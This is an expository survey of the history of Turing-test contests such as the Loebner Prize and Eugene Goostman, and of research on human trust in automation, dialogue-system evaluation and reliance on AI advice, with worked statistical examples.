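Hugh Loebner, a theatre equipment manufacturer, funded a prize for the most human-like program. The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired a committee that included Weizenbaum. The committee knew that no program could pass as human under open questioning, so each program had a single topic. Judges had to stay on that topic and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

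Ten judges with no special knowledge of computing held typed conversations of about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. The committee had planned on four people and about fifteen minutes per conversation, but some of the rented computers failed. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line in the ranking between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The program with the highest average rank won.

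On average, both people ranked above every program. Five judges mistook the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program on "whimsical conversation", for a human. Judges made the same mistake twice about a program by Colby that discussed relationship problems, and once about a simulated seven-year-old. Some judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer. Shieber, a referee at the event, counted three such judges, while Epstein put the number at two. At least one thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

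One newspaper reported that a computer had fooled half of the panel. Weintraub's program did, but across all the programs the judges were wrong in only 8 of 60 decisions. By Shieber's count, they were also wrong in 3 of their 20 decisions about people. Their hit rate (programs correctly identified) was therefore 0.87 and their false-alarm rate (people mistaken for programs) was 0.15, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and almost no bias towards either answer. For Weintraub's program alone, d′ was about 1.

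These figures are only a rough guide because the decisions were not independent. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were human, and after the computer failures exactly two were. A judge who mistook Clay for a machine had to either count at least one program as human or ignore the instructions. Epstein replied that two judges had ignored them, and that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Shieber thought this conceded his point.

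Shieber called Weintraub's approach "PARRY's finesse". The program was advertised as whimsical, so its replies could pass as whimsy when it repeated a judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped or said something irrelevant. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but both methods broke the rule against trickery.

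Contestants kept using personas after the organisers dropped the topic restriction in the mid-1990s. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes an Australian entry that posed as a 14-year-old castaway using the web to ask for rescue.

### The critics and the organisers

Shieber objected that the restrictions removed the reason for running a Turing test. We learn much less from a program that passes for human only when discussing dry martinis than from one that survives open questioning. Nobody could say where a topic ended, either. If the topic is Washington, DC, a judge may presumably ask about the zoo, but a question about marmosets in the zoo may really be about marmosets. A narrower subject also doesn't necessarily make the program's job easier. An engineer can define and test a task such as withdrawing money, but a conversation about finance can lead to any subject.

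Shieber also thought that an annual prize rewarded the wrong work. He argued that the Kremer prize for human-powered flight succeeded because its goal was clear and just beyond existing technology. He imagined a flight prize in 1492 that went every year to whoever got highest. The first winner would put springs on his shoes, the next year's contestants would build bigger springs, and nobody would have time to invent the wing. In 1992 Weintraub won the Loebner Prize again with the same strategy, this time on "men vs. women". Shieber would have preferred a committee to give an occasional award for discoveries.

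Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford rejected the contest and argued that passing the test is not a sensible aim for AI research. One of their objections was that researchers usually design experiments to find a difference, whereas a machine passes the Turing test when judges fail to find one. Judges can fail because the machine talks like a person, but also because they are careless, have only seven minutes or are not allowed to ask useful questions, so a badly run test favours the machine.

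Researchers can answer part of this objection statistically. They can decide in advance how small a difference they will ignore, then collect enough judgements to rule out a larger one. For example, to show with a 95% interval that judges identify the machine between 45% and 55% of the time, they need nearly 400 independent judgements, even if exactly half are correct. Colby and Hilf had 41 from psychiatrists. A larger sample would have narrowed their interval, but it would not have improved the questions the judges read.

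Loebner replied to Shieber that the contest measured the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). That would require similar conditions each year, but between 2003 and 2008 the time allowed went from five minutes to more than twenty and back to five. A program might therefore have fooled more judges than its predecessor because it was better or because its judges had less time.

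Epstein maintained that the committee had changed the test as Turing would have done. Dennett expected the contest to teach little about AI for a long time, but perhaps something about social psychology. The 1991 results partly support his view, since the judge who distrusted Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare revealed an assumption about people. Shieber doubted that firm conclusions would follow, because nobody had designed the event as a controlled experiment.

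### Eugene Goostman, 2014

On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges had five-minute typed conversations with five programs, each alongside a simultaneous conversation with a hidden human. A third of the judges mistook a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

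Vladimir Veselov and two colleagues began programming Goostman in 2001. They gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, who wrote English as a second language and had a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. Veselov chose the age because a 13-year-old knows some things but isn't expected to know everything.

Critics disputed the pass mark. Warwick took the 30% threshold from a prediction Turing made, which was separate from Turing's criterion for passing. Other programs had also exceeded 30% before Goostman. Weintraub's program fooled half of its judges in 1991, and in 2011 a version of the program Cleverbot was judged human in 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in India. Warwick replied that his event had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, independent verification and no topics set in advance. The absence of set topics is a fair answer to the comparison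 with 1991.

The sample was also small for a claim about crossing a threshold. With 10 of 30 judges fooled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%. Goostman had fooled 29% of judges in a similar contest in 2012, just short of the threshold. On a panel of 30, the gap between the two results is about one judge.

Most of the criticism was about Goostman's persona as a boy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and it answered that it couldn't make a choice right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it said "something between 2 and 4" and then asked about his job. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought that an untrained judge could easily mistake such replies for wit, but that the illusion fades for anyone who knows how these programs work. Turing had kept experts off his 1952 jury, so an expert's success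 in exposing Goostman does not by itself invalidate the judges' verdicts, though it helps explain them. The judges could ask about anything, as Warwick said, but the persona gave the program an excuse for not answering.

### What a persona does to the evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how such an excuse works. Suppose a program dodges half of the hard questions and an ordinary adult dodges 5% of them, so the program is ten times as likely to dodge any given one. After one dodge, a judge who started at even odds should be 91% sure of talking to a machine. If the judge is expecting a 13-year-old with limited English, who might dodge 40% of the same questions, the program is only 1.25 times as likely to dodge, and the judge should be only 56% sure.

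The program gives the same answers in both cases, but the persona lowers what the judge expects of a human, so bad answers become weak evidence of a machine. Even a judge who reasons perfectly will make more mistakes, and gullible judges may be fooled more often still. In signal detection terms, the curves for humans and machines overlap more, so d′ falls even though the program's abilities have not changed.

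Colby's group came closer to dealing with this problem than the contests did, because they compared PARRY with real paranoid patients. Judges could excuse the patients' odd replies for the same reason as the program's. The equivalent for Goostman would have been a comparison with 13-year-old Ukrainian boys writing in English. Matching the humans to the persona makes the comparison fairer, but the program still has little to do.

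The random version of PARRY is the more useful control because it keeps the persona but removes any connection between question and answer. If judges find such a version as hard to identify as the original, the result is weak evidence that the original can hold a conversation. Neither the 1991 contest nor the 2014 one included such a control. Some later tests of large language models include ELIZA, a very simple program, for comparison.

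## Trust in automation and satisfaction with dialogue systems, 1987 to 2004

Operators of automated factories in the 1980s knew which parts were machines, but had to decide when to leave the work to them. Engineers who studied such systems had little use for the question of whether machines think. They measured how people responded to machines that already did a job, because an operator could waste a good automatic controller by switching it off or let a faulty one do damage by not checking it.

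In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) recall that the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

### Muir's model of trust

In 1987 Bonnie Muir, a researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed that theories of trust between people could explain why operators use some machines and reject others. Muir later combined two such theories. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described what we expect of those we trust, including that they are competent and will meet their responsibilities to us. The psychologist John Rempel and colleagues had described how trust develops in close relationships, where people rely first on a partner's predictability,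 then on a more general sense that the partner is dependable, and finally on faith.

Muir and Neville Moray tested the combined model in *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996), using a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could run by hand or leave to automatic pumps. They found that trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Operators used the pumps they trusted and checked them less often.

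Trust developed in the reverse of the expected order, with faith the best predictor of trust at first and predictability the best at the end. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 students, but found that dependability was the best predictor. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) published the same conclusion in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. The new plant closely followed the old one, so the machine is unlikely to explain the difference. Students in 2020 had grown up with automated devices, which may have changed what they expected of a pump, but groups this small can also differ by chance.

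### Faults in the pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Moray used the simulated plant to track trust from trial to trial. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version in which the plant produces orange juice. The operator controls the juice pump, the steam pump and a heater, and tries to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to send it through again. New settings take a while to have an effect.

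*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Operators completed 60 trials over three days, the first 10 for training. They could set each pump and the heater to automatic or manual. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced a fault that stopped a pump from responding accurately. The operators rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial.

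Trust rose a little while the plant worked and fell much further after each fault. Both the loss and the recovery took more than one trial. Lee and Moray therefore fitted an equation that predicted trust from the plant's latest output, whether a fault had occurred, and the operator's trust on the previous trial. Because of that last term, a trust rating partly reflects the operator's earlier experience with the plant, so two operators who have just watched the same faultless trial may give different ratings if one of them saw a fault shortly before.

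Trust in a machine also depends on how well the person using it performs. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick which of two images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants made a choice, saw a computer's suggestion, made a final choice, learnt whether it was correct and then rated their trust in the computer. Correct suggestions raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong, and wrong suggestions lowered it more when the final choice was also wrong. The computer was equally accurate within each comparison, so the differences in trust came from the participants' own performance.

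### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray found that trust alone did not predict which operators would switch to manual control, since an operator who distrusts an automatic pump may keep using it if they have even less confidence in their own ability to run it. In a second study, published in 1994, they asked operators to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators generally chose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when it did not. Together with each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control, the two ratings accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers.

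Gao and Lee later turned this into a model of how the decision develops. Leaving out random variation, trust at step n is

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

where B is how capable the operator currently believes the automation to be, and s sets how quickly trust catches up with that belief. Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form. The operator switches to manual control when trust minus self-confidence falls below −θ, and back to automatic when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds the operator carries on as before.

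Suppose an operator begins with trust of 0.9 and a steady self-confidence of 0.6. A fault lowers the automation's apparent capability from 0.9 to 0.2 for three steps and is then repaired. The table uses s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, both from Gao and Lee.

| Step | Apparent capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
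| 2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.22 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.22 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.28 | Automatic |

The operator keeps using the faulty automation for two steps, then avoids the repaired automation for four. An observer who saw only step 6 would see the operator rejecting a working controller.

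The example also assumes that the operator can see how the automation would perform while it is switched off. Gao and Lee point out that this is true of only some systems. An air traffic controller can watch the radar without acting on it, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. A person who has stopped using a machine like the sorter gets no evidence that it has improved.

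Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 operators, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in four experimental conditions. They had chosen some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so these figures show that the model can describe these operators' behaviour but don't show how well it would predict the behaviour of new operators.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, reported a result that fits the rule badly. Operators switched to manual control when the automation failed, but very few switched to automatic control when faults impaired manual control. Most kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. If they were comparing trust with self-confidence, their self-confidence must have been slow to fall after their own failures.

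### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

By the late 1990s researchers had many examples of people using automation badly. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defined terms to describe them. *Use* is an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, as on the Royal Majesty, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, as in the paper mills. *Abuse* is committed by designers and managers who automate a task without considering how this will affect the people left in charge.

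Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which can far outnumber genuine ones when faults are rare. A warning system that catches 99% of dangerous faults and wrongly sounds on 5% of safe checks has a high sensitivity (d′ of about 4). But if only one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, 1,000 checks will produce about 50 false alarms and one genuine one. Operators will soon learn that almost every alarm is false.

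When operators ignore an alarm whose designer set the threshold without allowing for how rare faults are, an investigator could call this disuse and blame the operators, or could blame the designer. The operators' behaviour is the same under either explanation, so the investigator cannot tell who was at fault just from how often they ignored the alarm.

### An experiment on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information and thinking about it. It can lead to an omission error, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not signal it, or a commission error, in which someone follows the aid's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

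Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers "flew" a basic flight simulator. All of them had flight instruments, which were always right. Half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect.

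Students who had the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments missed 3% of those events. Students with the computer followed its recommendations about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted them.

The first result is persuasive because students with the computer had all the information that the control group had. The difference therefore came from how having the aid changed their use of the instruments, rather than from events that were too hard to notice.

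These error rates cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they do not by themselves show that pilots would be safer without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that people miss 3% of events without an aid, but with one they miss 1% of the events it announces and 41% of those it fails to announce. The aid would then increase the total number of missed events only if it failed to announce more than 5% of them. If it failed less often than that, people would miss fewer events overall but still show automation bias whenever it failed.

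The students were also not pilots, but training may not make professionals less reliant on automation. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See reviewed this research in 2004 and tried to clear up confusion about what trust is, which some researchers had defined as a belief and others as an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, a person's expectation that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which shapes what people intend to do, but circumstances such as a lack of time can stop them from doing it.

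High trust is desirable only if the machine is capable enough to justify it, so Lee and See described three ways trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. If a navigation system finds the best route 70 times in 100, a driver who expects it to do so 95 times trusts it too much, and one who expects 40 trusts it too little.

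*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three weather services are right on 65, 80 and 95 days out of 100, and someone expects them to be right on 78, 80 and 82. The person's trust is correct on average, but they expect a difference of only 4 days between the worst service and the best, when the real difference is 30. A study that reported only the averages would miss this error.

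*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a machine or a particular moment. A driver may trust a car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front but not to park itself, which Lee and See call functional specificity. If the driver also trusts it less when snow covers the lane markings, that is temporal specificity. The trust of Muir and Moray's operators had some functional specificity, because their distrust of one function of a component spread to that component's other function but not to a separate component.

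Lee and See's diagram puts trust on one axis and capability on the other, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration, but calibration is hard to measure. The examples above work because the person and the machine have scores in the same unit, days or journeys out of 100. A trust rating of 7 on a 10-point scale does not necessarily mean that the operator expects the machine to succeed 70% of the time, so researchers cannot tell whether a 7 is too high for a machine that succeeds on 80% of trials. Ratings can show that trust rises and falls with capability, but finding over-reliance requires either numerical predictions or a record of what people did. Newer studies of AI advice mostly use records of what people did, counting how often they accept wrong advice and reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews these studies.

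### A questionnaire for trust

Most experimenters before 2000 wrote their own trust questions, often a single rating. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury wanted a scale based on what people mean by "trust". They collected words related to trust and distrust, asked people how closely the words were related, and grouped the ones people treated as similar. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000) presents the resulting scale, which has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

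Five statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, such as that it is reliable. Researchers usually reverse the answers to the five distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all twelve answers.

In 2019 Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues reported that answers on the scale tend to be positive. A habit of agreeing with every statement can explain only a little of this tendency, because the five negative statements are reverse-scored. A person who answered 7 to everything would score 1 on those five and 7 on the other seven, for an average of 4.5, just above the midpoint of 4. To average 6, a person has to reject the negative statements as well as accept the positive ones.

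A positive bias in ratings works like a judge's criterion in signal detection. If it raises everyone's score by the same amount, a researcher can still compare two systems rated by similar people. But the researcher can't conclude from one system's average of 5 that people trust it more than they distrust it. Comparisons also become unreliable near the top of the scale, where a better system has little room to score higher.

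Timing is another limitation. Yang and colleagues gave participants the 12 statements once, at the end of the experiment, but asked for a simple rating after each of the 40 trials. Only the repeated ratings could show trust falling after a mistake and then recovering.

Questionnaires about people's general attitudes to automation do not reliably identify who will misuse it. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's "complacency", meaning their readiness to trust automation, and then asked them to watch for failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, highly complacent participants detected 53.4% of the failures and less complacent participants 18.7%.

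### Wizard-of-Oz studies

Before engineers could build a computer system that people could speak or type to in ordinary language, they needed to know how people would talk to it, but they could not find out until the system existed. So they had a hidden person play the system. John Kelley, who used this method in the early 1980s to develop a calendar program, named it after the Wizard of Oz, who works a frightening machine from behind a curtain.

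One of the best-known examples is the "listening typewriter" that John Gould, John Conti and Todd Hovanyecz simulated at IBM in 1983. Participants dictated letters to what seemed to be a computer that recognised speech. Machines were still years from being able to do this, so a typist in another room typed the participants' words, and the computer displayed only those in its permitted vocabulary. The researchers varied the size of that vocabulary and whether speakers had to pause between words. They found that even some limited versions let people compose letters about as well as by traditional methods.

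In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a human poses as a machine, which reverses the Turing test. The pretence matters because people adjust their language to their listener. Nils Dahlbäck, Arne Jönsson and Lars Ahrenberg argued in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993) that recordings of conversations between two people are therefore a poor guide to how users will talk to a computer.

Wizard of Oz studies avoid the failings of a real machine, but their results depend on the abilities of the wizard, the person simulating the system. A wizard who understands every request gives participants a better system than anyone can build, so their satisfaction will be higher than it would be with a real one. Wizards may also improve with practice, so the last participants use a different system from the first. Researchers limit this by giving the wizard written rules and a menu of ready-made replies.

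Researchers can also have the wizard make mistakes on purpose. If they randomly assign participants to a wizard who mishears either 5% or 20% of requests, and keep everything else the same, they can measure how recognition errors affect people. That effect would be harder to isolate by comparing two finished products, because the products would differ in many other ways.

### PARADISE and user satisfaction

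By the mid-1990s, dialogue systems could read out email or train times over the telephone, and their developers needed a way to compare them. A benchmark with one correct reply per question did not suit conversation, because many good dialogues can lead a caller to the same train time. Developers could count successful calls, turns or seconds, but the ranking often depended on the measure, since one system might succeed more often while another finished sooner.

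In *PARADISE: A Framework for Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents* (1997), Marilyn Walker, Diane Litman, Candace Kamm and Alicia Abella, then at AT&T, proposed using users' satisfaction to set how much each measure should count.

A PARADISE study starts by giving callers set tasks, such as finding an evening train between two cities. The researchers write each task as a table of attributes and correct values: departure city, arrival city, time of day and departure time. After the call, they compare the values that the system and the caller arrived at with the correct ones. They measure success with the kappa statistic:

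κ = [P(A) − P(E)] / [1 − P(E)]

P(A) is the share of values that agree with the key, and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. If a task has two equally likely answers and 90% of values are right, κ is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. With ten equally likely answers, the same 90% gives a κ of about 0.89, because guessing would get fewer right. κ therefore lets researchers compare systems whose tasks differ in how easy the answers are to guess.

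Next the researchers record the costs of each dialogue, such as the number of turns, the time taken, and how often the caller had to correct the system. The callers then fill in a questionnaire about how satisfied they were. The formula for performance is

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the costs and Σ means that the researchers add up the weighted costs. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and turns are on the same scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of measures that best predicts the callers' satisfaction.

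Suppose the regression gives success a weight of 0.5 and subtracts the number of turns with a weight of 0.3. A dialogue that is one standard deviation above average in success and two above average in turns scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A dialogue that is average on both scores 0. The regression predicts that these callers would prefer the average dialogue, because the other's extra success does not make up for its extra length.

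PARADISE measures task success separately from what it calls dialogue costs, such as the number of turns, and uses data to estimate how much weight each should get, which developers would otherwise have to guess. It cannot separate the system's effect on a dialogue from the user's. A dialogue may take 30 turns because the system misheard the caller or because the caller kept changing the request, and the formula counts the length against the system in both cases. Randomly assigning callers to systems evens this out when researchers compare groups. But the weights still depend on which callers supplied the data, since impatient callers would give length a larger weight than patient ones.

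The weights are also correlational. If poor speech recognition both lengthens calls and annoys callers, the regression may give length a large weight even if callers do not mind long calls. A developer who then shortened the dialogues by cutting useful questions would not make callers more satisfied. To find out whether length matters, the developer would have to vary it while holding recognition quality constant, as a Wizard-of-Oz study can.

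N measures everything relative to the average of the dialogues in a study, so scores from separate studies are not comparable either. If every system improved equally before next year's study, the average score would still be 0.

Satisfaction is an uncertain guide to whether a system worked. When Walker and colleagues applied PARADISE to working telephone systems, one of the strongest predictors of satisfaction was whether callers believed they had completed the task. A caller who writes down the wrong train time also believes this, and fills in the questionnaire before discovering the mistake.

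## Reliance on algorithmic advice, 2015 to 2026

Since about 2015, much of the research on reliance has dealt with situations in which a system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. The person has more choice than the operator in the pasteurisation plant, who could either leave a pump on automatic or run it by hand. For example, a manager who expects to sell 100 coats and sees a program forecast 140 can keep the first number, switch to the second or settle on 120. Experimenters can score both the system's answer and the person's, so they can find out whether people follow the advice when they should.

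### First answer, advice, final answer

The usual experiment comes from research on how people take advice from each other. It uses a design called the judge-advisor system, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described in 1995. The judge is the person who has to decide, and the advisor can be a person or a program. The judge answers alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

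When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that someone weighs 143 pounds, is then advised 163, and settles on 153. The weight of advice is (153 − 143)/(163 − 143), or 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure is erratic when the first guess is close to the advice. For example, a judge who moves from 162 to 165 after the same advice scores 3. Researchers usually count scores above 1 as 1 and scores below 0 as 0.

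People underuse advice even when it comes from other people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) summarises earlier findings that someone with one randomly chosen advisor should generally average their own answer with the advisor's, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In practice, people move only 30% to 35% of the way towards the advice. A low weight on an algorithm's advice therefore doesn't by itself show that someone distrusts algorithms, because they may underweight everyone's advice.

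### Aversion and appreciation

Statistical formulas often predict better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons of the two in 1954, and a review of 136 studies in 2000 found algorithms about 10% more accurate on average. Many people still prefer human forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one possible reason, that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

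In their first study, 361 people played the role of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw a statistical model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 more students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

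In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model outperformed people. Participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. For example, a driver may well stop trusting a navigation system that picks a slow route, but drivers rarely stop trusting their own judgement after picking one themselves.

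This reluctance may make businesses' forecasts less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, since firms that adopt algorithms may be better run in other ways.

People soon used "algorithm aversion" to mean a general dislike of algorithms, which the experiments had not shown. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than they chose themselves or another person.

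Logg and colleagues then ran their own experiments using the judge-advisor design. In one, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged earlier participants' guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when participants predicted how popular songs would be and who would find whom attractive. Researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

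The two sets of results are compatible. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found depended on seeing the algorithm fail, which Logg's participants had not. Most of Dietvorst's participants also chose between the model and themselves, while Logg's received advice from either an algorithm or other people. People tend to overrate their own judgement relative to both people and algorithms, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Overrating one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and participants who had seen the model perform were still less willing to choose it.

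People can also prefer an algorithm to other advisors and still use it too little. The advice of 163 pounds was almost perfect, so participants who gave it a weight of 0.45 would have done better to move further. (They had no way of knowing this.)

### When some of the advice is wrong

Most systems give wrong advice some of the time, so more reliance isn't always better, and researchers need to know which advice people follow as well as how much. The obvious method is to count how often people's final answers match right advice and how often they match wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that a match doesn't show that the advice had any influence, since the person may already have had the same answer in mind.

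They therefore ask for a first answer and look only at cases where the advice contradicts it. For questions with two possible answers, this leaves two situations and a ratio for each:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people adopt after a wrong first answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people reject after a right first answer.

An invented example shows how these ratios relate to accuracy. A person and an AI system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions:

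| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

The person alone gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Assume that people keep their answer when the advice agrees with it. They will then get the 56 right and the 6 wrong whatever happens, and the rest depends on the 38 disagreements. The number of correct final answers is

56 + 24 × (relative AI reliance) + 14 × (relative self-reliance)

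Someone who always follows the AI has ratios of 1 and 0 and gets 80 right. Someone with ratios of 0.75 and 0.5 gets 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 right, one more than the AI alone. This is a narrow case of complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Someone who could tell good advice from bad every time would get 94 right.

In this example, a person who accepts the same share p of the AI's right and wrong advice when the two disagree gets 70 + 10p right, which is at most the AI's own score of 80. To beat the AI, they have to accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

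### What explanations and forced thinking did

Many researchers hoped that an AI system's explanations would help people notice its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's advice. For half the participants, the program also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. The program was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

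| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer | 30% | 39% |
| Wrong advice rejected after a right first answer | 72% | 69% |
| First answers correct | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final answers correct | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise from 30% to 39% was borderline statistically significant, and the drop from 72% to 69% could easily have been due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations reduced under-reliance without making people follow bad advice.

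They also took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two ratios together suggest that people could barely tell it from right advice. Participants adopted the other 28% of wrong advice and only 30% of right advice. They mostly kept their first answers, whatever the program advised. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, was close to zero (about 0.04).

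With highlighted words, participants adopted 39% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, for a d′ of about 0.23. The gap between these two rates widened by 7 percentage points, but that could easily be due to chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 3 points and the change in the gap has a standard error of roughly 6.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same ratios and found a clearer drawback. People adopted more of the right advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features. But with examples, they also rejected less of the wrong advice, by 1 to 25 percentage points compared with no explanation.

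The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment's design and reanalyses its data. Online participants classified the sentiment of texts or answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as people, because in some earlier experiments the AI had been so much better than the participants that they had little to add. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw an explanation of its preferred answer, of its top two answers, or of one or two depending on its confidence.

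People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if an explanation makes any answer more convincing.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tried to make people think about a question before accepting the AI's answer. In their experiment on nutrition, some participants had to decide before seeing the recommendation, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), summarizes the result of such "cognitive forcing" as less over-reliance but more effort. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose a design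 by asking its users would probably have picked a less effective one.

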